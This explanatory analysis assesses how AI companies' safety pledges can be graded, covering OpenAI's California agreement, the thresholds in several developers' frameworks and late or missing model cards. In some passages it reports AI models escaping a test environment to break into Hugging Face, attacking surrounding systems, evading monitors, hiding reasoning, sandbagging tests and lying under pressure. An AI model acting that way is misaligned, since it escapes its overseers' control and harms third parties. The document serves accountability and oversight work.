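OpenAI's pledges to California differ from the others because they are part of a signed agreement with a public official. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to make sure OpenAI would prioritise safety.

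Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit keeps control of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The company must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the committee's chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board. The two sides can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, which was not possible with the other three sets of pledges.

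*OpenAI Report Card*, a website written by critics of OpenAI, assessed the company's record around the first anniversary of the agreement. The critics quote a May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own, and it matches one described in EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026). EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups that has repeatedly asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI. Lia Russell, in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, called its members "AI-skeptical groups". The website writers' views don't make the assessment wrong, but they are a good reason to compare it with the text of the agreement.

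The comparison mostly supports the authors' account of the board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The authors concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still also sat on the company's board. Their worry about independence is reasonable, but Bonta's office negotiated a requirement for one more separate director, so the criticism applies to the deal at least as much as to OpenAI's compliance with it.

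Even this simple requirement leaves some room for argument, because the agreement called for the separate director to be a "current" nonprofit director. If that meant someone already on the board in October 2025, a new appointee would not count. The report card has no reason to read the agreement in OpenAI's favour, however, and it accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

Their assessment of safety is less reliable as a check on the agreement. In the heading, they accuse OpenAI of having dismantled safety teams since removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. According to the details underneath, OpenAI dissolved four teams over roughly two years, so at least some of this happened before the agreement, which did not commit OpenAI to keeping any particular team. They also write that the nonprofit has to properly staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee.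 The California Attorney General's text instead requires the for-profit company to provide the resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, and that clause does not mention the committee. OpenAI may still deserve criticism for closing the teams, but a grader should record that criticism separately from broken promises.

Not For Private Gain (2026), another group of critics, examined the same agreement shortly before Christiano's appointment. It considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public", but also reports testimony in OpenAI's favour. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, said at a trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. This is better evidence than a clause giving the committee the power to do so, although the public doesn't know which models he meant or why the committee wanted them delayed.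 The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, but noted that much of the relevant information is not public.

It also raised OpenAI's promise, in its Preparedness Framework, to review the document at least once a year and update it if necessary. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months. OpenAI may have skipped the review, or it may have reviewed the framework and decided to change nothing. Not For Private Gain points out that the text still didn't reflect the company's new structure, which makes a careful review less likely. If OpenAI had also promised to publish the date and result of each review, outsiders could check whether the reviews took place.

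California's attorney general is in a better position than either group to check compliance, because his office has access to evidence that graders can't see. Under the agreement, senior people at OpenAI make themselves available to the office every quarter, and OpenAI has to give it timely information about the company's operations. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by its AI agents, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relied on unfair-competition and nuisance law.

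### What counts as keeping half a promise

All four checks covered only companies that had made the pledge in question. They differed in the proof they accepted and in how they treated a pledge that a company had partly kept:

| Pledge | Companies graded | Accepted proof | Treatment of partial fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 signatories | Companies' public documents | Yes-or-no marks on 30 indicators, then a percentage |
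| Seoul commitments | 16 original signatories | Published frameworks, and evidence of action where available | A letter grade |
| Elections accord | 27 signatories | Companies' own reports, unchecked | A separate "partial" rating |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | OpenAI | Public records, press reports and the authors' own reading | A verdict in words on each subject |

The method for scoring the White House commitments is the easiest to repeat, but the overall percentage can hide a serious failure. Meta scored 67% overall despite scoring zero for protecting its model weights, because the three indicators for that protection make up only a tenth of the total. The ranking alone doesn't show this, but the researchers published all the individual marks, so readers most concerned about theft can look them up.

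A "partial" rating for the elections accord often means that a company described only part of its work, so the rating doesn't show whether the work itself was complete or barely started. The letter grades for the Seoul commitments combine whether a company published a framework with how good the framework was. A better grade could therefore mean either that a company published its first framework or that it improved a weak one.

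The verdict on OpenAI's board, though written by people hostile to the company, is more useful here because it distinguishes what the promise literally said from what it was for. The same distinction would help with newer pledges. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot programme for outside evaluators appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. A grader could call that promise kept or broken, but either label would leave out information readers would want.

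Publishing the facts behind the label would be more informative. For xAI's Seoul pledge, a scorecard could list the deadline, the dates of the draft and the final framework, and whether each was binding. Readers could then decide how much the six months mattered.

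## Scoring if-then commitments before and after they are triggered

The pledges in those four checks had taken effect or passed a deadline. A company has neither kept nor broken an if-then commitment until a model reaches the trigger, but a grader still has to decide how much credit to give the commitment.

### Ways to score an untested promise

Suppose Calder, the invented company from earlier, promises to halt development once one of its models can attack well-defended computer systems by itself, and a grader has ten points to give for this promise. The simplest choice is to award all ten as soon as Calder publishes the promise in clear terms. Other people can check the wording and reach the same score, but Calder gets the points even if it has no intention of halting.

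The grader could instead give no credit for the commitment until one of Calder's models reaches the threshold. This avoids rewarding empty promises, but Calder then gets the same score as a company that has promised nothing, and readers learn nothing about the most serious commitments until the danger has arrived.

Five points would be a compromise, although a company that had always kept its word would get the same score as one that had often broken it. The grader could instead multiply the ten points by the probability that Calder will keep the promise if it is triggered. This credibility discount makes the most sense in principle, but graders have little evidence for estimating the probability.

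SaferAI gives credit for the text, so two companies that publish the same firm sentence get the same mark whatever their records.

The Future of Life Institute treats promises differently in different parts of its index. An untested promise earns no credit in the risk assessment domain, which covers only assessments that companies have carried out. In the safety frameworks domain, reviewers grade published documents and choose how to weight the indicators. In 2026 they used this discretion partly to discount for credibility. For example, they described xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding" because xAI had not said who had the authority to act on them. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how large the discount was. Companies without a framework could still gain a little credit for having signed relevant commitments.

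AI Lab Watch's blog also looked at how far a text binds the company. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it called OpenAI's 2025 framework better than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally didn't say how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. The blog judged the wording without a formula, which is closer to SaferAI's approach than to a discount based on a company's record.

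### A worked example of the credibility discount

None of the three publishes a formula for credibility, but a simple one is easy to write down. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

A Beta distribution is a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters work here like counts of kept and broken promises, and its mean is the first divided by their sum. A grader who knows nothing about Calder might start from Beta(2,2), as if Calder had already kept two promises and broken two. The mean is then 2/4, or 0.5.

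Four of Calder's if-then commitments then fall due, and Calder keeps three and breaks one. The grader adds these to the starting counts and gets Beta(5,3), with a mean of 5/8, or 0.625.

Calder might also withdraw the new promise before it is triggered. If there is a 20% chance of this each year and the trigger is two years away, the promise has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of still being in place then. If it is, Calder has a 0.625 chance of keeping it. The chance of both is 0.64 × 0.625 = 0.40, so Calder gets four of the ten points.

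Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Chance of keeping it | Chance it survives | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.625 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Calder has no record | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| The grader counts the broken promise as kept | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| The trigger is four years away | 0.625 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| The yearly chance of withdrawal is 40% | 0.625 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

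The chance of withdrawal matters at least as much as the record here. The record also has only four cases, so the estimate of 0.625 has a standard deviation of about 0.16, and a true rate below one half would not be surprising.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats all promises alike. Finishing a filter before a launch is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development, so keeping three promises of the first kind is weak evidence that a company would keep one of the second. The record is also biased, because companies usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a promise can't count as broken until the threshold is officially crossed. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as describing "an enormous amount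 of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

Even so, several if-then commitments have now fallen due in public, or arguably have, and graders can start to build a record from them.

### Anthropic and ASL-3

Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. The third level, ASL-3, was required if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters against requests for help with such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had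 for earlier models.

Anthropic acted on a suspicion, which is more cautious than its promise required, and a grader should give it credit for that. The security half of the promise is harder to grade because Anthropic had relaxed the insider requirements a week earlier, and outsiders do not know whether its security would have met the old standard. That evidence alone does not justify calling the promise broken, but marking it simply as "kept" would hide the revision. A scorecard could list the misuse safeguards as kept and the security safeguards as kept after a late change, with both dates.

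### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs certain safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, its first system at High biological capability, with added biosafety controls. A coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, received the first High rating in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026.

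OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, which cover professional hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and full attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

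For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI had promised security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI introduced extensive protections against misuse. It did not claim to have the required misalignment safeguards, and argued that they were not yet due.

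OpenAI reasoned that these safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

The wording gives OpenAI's reading some support, but not much. The framework's table of thresholds has one column for risks and another for required safeguards. Long-range autonomy appears in the risk column, but the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without that condition. In a separate table, OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a subject for research and proposes a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked area. That could mean every High model or only a High model that is also autonomous.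 OpenAI's reading is possible, but it requires applying a condition from the risk column to the safeguards column, and outsiders had little reason to do that before OpenAI said they should.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rules before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

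Even on OpenAI's reading, its case depends on how well it can measure autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. The system card also reports that a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. This result weakens OpenAI's conclusion, although working for a long time on an assigned task is different from planning an attack alone.

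OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cyber capability and autonomy. It treated the cyber capability as present because it could not rule it out, and autonomy as absent because it lacked evidence for it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, the misalignment safeguards would have been required on either reading. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use, but wrote that it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards and that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the report its framework describes.

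A fair scorecard would mark the misuse promise as kept. It would mark the misalignment promise as broken based on its plain wording, and include OpenAI's interpretation of it alongside.

### xAI's limit on lying

A numeric threshold should prevent this kind of argument. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

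xAI's reply was that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts by itself, as coding models often do. The objection is reasonable, but a grader does not need to settle it. The rule as Gallagher describes it had no exception for coding models, and xAI could have written one a week earlier. This is the clearest broken promise among the cases here.

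xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. Taken at face value, the company kept its promise that time. However, a score so close to the line is also what one would expect if a company had worked toward the test, and the public can't tell from the number whether the model became more honest in general. A grader should count the promise as kept and give xAI little extra credit for the safety of the model.

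### Whether an OpenAI model was already "Critical"

OpenAI's strongest promise was to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

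Critics argued that this promise was triggered in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Calvin said that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the framework, but he saw room for dispute because it was unclear whether the previously unknown flaws the models had used covered "all severity levels". For example, the framework might require a flaw that gives an attacker deep control over an operating system.

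Johnston's doubt applies only to the first route to Critical. The second route does not mention severity, so the critics have a stronger case under it. Their case depends on whether Hugging Face counted as a well-defended target and whether the attack counted as new, and OpenAI had not defined either term precisely enough to settle this.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. OpenAI gave a partial answer in August, writing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In September it called a different model the first to be designated Critical. OpenAI had evidently decided that the unreleased model fell short of Critical, but it did not give its reasons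 in either announcement.

The break-in also weakened OpenAI's argument from February. Johnston pointed out that the models had reportedly worked independently for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. If so, the framework required the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, even on OpenAI's own reading.

A grader can't honestly mark the Critical promise as kept or broken in this case. "Trigger disputed" would be more accurate. A company should not get a clean record by leaving the question open, and this grade would put some pressure on OpenAI to explain its decision.

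### GPT-6 Astra and the partial halt

Two weeks after that dispute, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a coming model called Astra reaching the threshold for Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all uses in which the model could take actions. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

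On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and gave only a smaller group access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

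OpenAI clearly made a sacrifice. It described "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. But it had promised to halt development and halted only part of it. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, along with smaller-scale work on other models.

The two-week pause is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI later said it had paused training to secure its systems after the Hugging Face break-in, and it might have done so without any promise about Critical models. The hold on the largest run and the restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the framework affected what the company did.

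OpenAI could argue that it had promised only a partial halt. The halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company listed new security controls on the day it announced its concern. If those controls met a Critical standard, work that complied with them could continue immediately.

OpenAI had not published a Critical standard in advance. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* had raised this problem in July, after OpenAI restored limited internal access to long-running models it had withdrawn. The post calls the condition for ending a halt "completely circular", since OpenAI both sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. Its review of company frameworks and related research found many numerical thresholds for when a company must act but almost none for when it may resume. The main exception was a set of security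 levels for protecting model weights.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement what refusal rate would have been too low, so readers cannot tell whether Astra is good enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch, also reports that Astra was better than Sol at hiding incriminating reasoning from monitors, at least when testers told it to.

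OpenAI mostly kept its promise. It acted before it was certain, gave up valuable training time and told the public. A grader could reasonably withhold some credit because some work continued and the standard was unpublished.

It is less clear how well this record predicts the next case. The Next Web, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, reported that OpenAI had divided its preparedness team's work among senior staff in other teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. The work continues, but OpenAI will handle the next trigger under a different structure from the one it had when it prepared for this one.

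### How much the disputed cases matter

Most of these cases have some part that a reasonable grader could mark either way:

| Case | What the company had promised | What happened | Company's position | Suggested mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic applied them, after relaxing the rules on insiders | It could not rule out that they were needed | Kept, with a late change to security |
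| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No deployment above 50% on MASK | xAI released it at 71.9% | The limit did not cover a coding model | Broken |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment | OpenAI applied only the first in full | The second required long-range autonomy | One kept, one broken on the plain wording |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, July 2026 | A halt at Critical | OpenAI did not call it Critical | No direct answer | Trigger disputed |
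| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | A halt at Critical | OpenAI halted part of the work | Its new controls were sufficient | Mostly kept |

The Beta formula shows how much the answers matter. A grader who accepts OpenAI's position throughout would count three promises as kept and the other two as not due. The three kept promises would be the biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, the misuse safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and the response to Astra. Starting from Beta(2,2), that gives Beta(5,2) and a mean of 0.71. A grader who sides with the critics throughout and counts a partial halt as a failure would record two promises kept and three broken, which gives Beta(4,5) and a mean of 0.44.

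OpenAI's credibility started at 0.5, so the same events can raise or lower it depending on how the grader reads a few sentences, and a more elaborate formula would not change that. It would help if graders listed each trigger and their reading of it, so that people who disagree about GPT-5.3-Codex could change that one entry and see the effect.

### Promises withdrawn before they fell due

Companies can also avoid a difficult trigger by changing the promise first, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on. The Future of Life Institute describes the new position as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do.

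One of the institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, but said it would do so only if overall risk did not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

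In the same revision, OpenAI also removed its commitment not to release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. A grader who counted every deleted sentence as a retreat would overstate this change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and the new framework still requires safeguards for a High model. Some safety experts praised the revision for its clearer categories.

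There is a good case for treating an openly announced withdrawal as a change of policy rather than a breach. Anthropic did not secretly continue past a threshold while claiming to follow its old rules. Companies need to be able to correct their frameworks, and some revisions make the frameworks stricter. If no model had reached the trigger, Anthropic had not broken any promise.

But other people may have relied on the promise. Gallagher notes that the major US developers told governments at the Seoul summit that they would maintain and adhere to their frameworks. A promise to pause is also meant to apply when pausing becomes hard, so it was never worth much if the company can cancel it as that moment approaches. If a scorecard only lowers the text score from then on, the company keeps all the credit it earned before cancelling.

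When a company weakens a commitment before it is triggered, its text score should always fall, because the original promise is gone. Whether the grader also records a breach should depend on how close the trigger was. A scorecard could set a fixed notice period, such as six months. If a model reached the old trigger within that period, the grader would judge the company's conduct by the old text.

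This rule would settle several of the cases above. Anthropic changed its insider requirements a week before Opus 4, so the old security standard would have applied. OpenAI published its narrower reading of the misalignment safeguards on the same day as the model it concerned, so the plain wording would have applied. As Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework just as its models were reaching the highest threshold. Astra reached Critical under the old version, so that version would still apply to it, whatever the new one contains.

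Anthropic's withdrawn pause promise is the hardest case for this rule. The grader would need to know whether, within six months, Anthropic had a model that would have forced a pause under the old policy. Anthropic's models became much better at hacking in that period, but this does not show that its safeguards fell short of the old policy's requirements. In August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Because that judgement was made under the new policy, a grader without an outside assessment against the old policy should lower Anthropic's text score and leave the question of a breach open.

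A withdrawal should also affect how much credit a company gets for its remaining promises. Five of the nine companies in the institute's index have published frameworks, and four of those five had weakened or dropped a pause pledge by July 2026. That was less than three years after Anthropic published the first policy of this kind. The 20% yearly chance of withdrawal in the worked example therefore looks too low for pause promises. At 40%, Calder would get just over two points out of ten for its promise, even though its record of keeping promises is unchanged.

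Some newer pledges would score even lower. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these pledges would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on the same verifiable terms. The companies have not defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. If the conditions took ten years to be met, a pledge with a 20% chance of being withdrawn each year would have about an 11% chance of still being in place.

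## Rushed launches and missing documentation

Often only a model's developer can run the tests that show whether it has reached a trigger. It is much easier to check whether the company documented a launch. The launch date is public, and the system card and the company's promise to publish it are normally dated, so different graders should count the same number of days between launch and card. Companies also release models several times a year, so a release record builds up faster than a record of kept and broken if-then commitments.

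### How to check a release

A grader can check a release in four steps:

1. Find the promise and copy its exact words. A company may have promised to run tests, to publish the results, or both.
2. Decide whether the release was in the promise's scope. Many promises cover only the most powerful models or significant updates.
3. Count the days from when the public could first use the model to when the company first published the card.
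4. Check that the card describes the model that shipped and covers the subjects the company promised to cover.

The third step can overstate delays when a developer lists only the date of a card's latest update, as Google DeepMind mostly does on its *Model cards* page. The date listed for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, which would make the card 94 days late, but Google published the first version on 16 April, after 22 days. Graders can find the original date in archived copies or in a change log like the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which lists every revision with its date.

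These are the records for five disputed releases:

| Model | Public launch | Documentation | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Card after 22 days | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card after 42 days | An adviser said xAI had tested it |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | No card of its own | An older model's evaluations applied |
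| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Card on launch day, without risk tiers | OpenAI was complying with the law |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing anything about safety tests. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared this with Google's 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on significant new models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The reports were to include the results of safety evaluations and adversarial testing. Google was telling customers that its new model led the field on many tests, so it is hard to argue that the promise did not apply.

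Google gave two explanations. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". Google published a six-page card on 16 April. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company said it would publish a detailed technical report only after making the 2.5 series generally available. It published that report in late June.

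In August 2025, 63 British parliamentarians signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK to the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They are right, since the label did not limit who could use the model or what for.

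It is harder to say that Google missed a deadline, because the White House promise did not set one. Rivals usually published a model card at launch, so Google was late by industry custom. The parliamentarians seem to have noticed the missing deadline, since they asked Google to define "deployment" and to publish a timeline for future safety reports.

Their main complaint concerned another Google promise, made at the Seoul summit, to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help to assess its models' risks. The first card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google had also not answered when Fortune asked directly whether British or American government testers had examined the model. PauseAI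 calls this lack of disclosure an explicit violation, but says the late card violated only the "spirit" of a different commitment.

According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. But a spokesperson told TIME that Google had given the institute access only after the launch. Companies that made the Seoul promise agreed to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company could keep the promise by admitting that no government had tested a model before release. Google took about five months to give a clear answer. A grader should record that delay separately from the 22 days Google took to publish the card, because the silence about testers is better evidence of a broken promise.

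### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI never published a separate system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which it released the same week, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

OpenAI has a good case under the White House definition, because GPT-4.1 was not more powerful overall than the best models available. A grader who marked this as a broken promise would be applying a rule that OpenAI had not agreed to. But the definition is very generous to companies, because a developer whose models are always slightly behind the leader's would never have to publish anything, even though its models could be nearly as dangerous. A scorecard could record that OpenAI broke no promise here and still give it no points for transparency about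 GPT-4.1.

xAI could not easily use the same defence for Grok 4, which it advertised as the most intelligent model in the world. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which include reporting publicly on models' capabilities and limitations, and its own draft framework spoke of sharing evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said shortly after the launch that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI didn't publish a card with results until 20 August.

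A grader checking in July would have found no card, while one checking in September would have found a card that was six weeks late. Both findings are accurate, so a scorecard should give the date of its check. The late card should earn back some credit, but not all of it, because people had already been using the model for six weeks without the information they needed to judge its risks.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

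Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models that spends longer reasoning about a problem. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had evaluated in November, had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

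When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model. Swagath (2026) gives this some support in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, which describes the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's "technical foundation", but this is a journalist's summary and doesn't establish which model users had been getting.

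A grader can reach a verdict without knowing whether the underlying model is new, because Google's promise depends on how much performance improved. Some of the jump from 31.1% to 84.6% may come from extra reasoning time, since the lower score is for Gemini 3 Pro outside Deep Think mode. But longer reasoning also makes a model more capable for users, so it would be odd to leave it out of a safety evaluation.

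Google may have kept its promise to test if it ran additional evaluations before the launch, but outsiders can't check because it did not publish the results with the update. Google DeepMind lists a card for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but none for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which suggests that the company once considered the mode different enough to document separately. The missing documentation may also matter legally, since SB 53 was in force by then and requires summaries of risk assessments at launch.

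A grader could fairly record the update as "tested, according to the company; results unpublished." Crediting the update with the November evaluations would be a mistake, because those were run on a weaker system.

### The missing risk tiers for Astra

OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, so the card passes any check based on its publication date. The Midas Project complained about what the card left out.

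By May 2026, OpenAI had published a second safety document alongside its Preparedness Framework. It uses this document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Tiers from 1 to 3 describe how far a model has advanced toward a risk. OpenAI said it would publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches.

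In September, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the required assessments. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers. The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of breaking the same law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It added that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

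The omission is more serious for some risks than for others. It matters little for cyberattacks, because readers can work out the tier themselves. OpenAI said in the card that Astra was Critical, and the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical closely matches the description of Tier 3. For manipulation, OpenAI could hardly have assigned a tier, because the new framework does not describe any.

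The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can, among other things, "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its reasoning. With a Tier 3 model, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that, when testers told it to, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. But in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

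OpenAI therefore published a good deal of evidence about loss of control, but not its conclusion. Readers can't tell from "sometimes" whether OpenAI considers Astra a Tier 1, Tier 2 or Tier 3 model. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers for each risk when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it followed that process, it already had a tier for Astra and could have added it to the card in a sentence.

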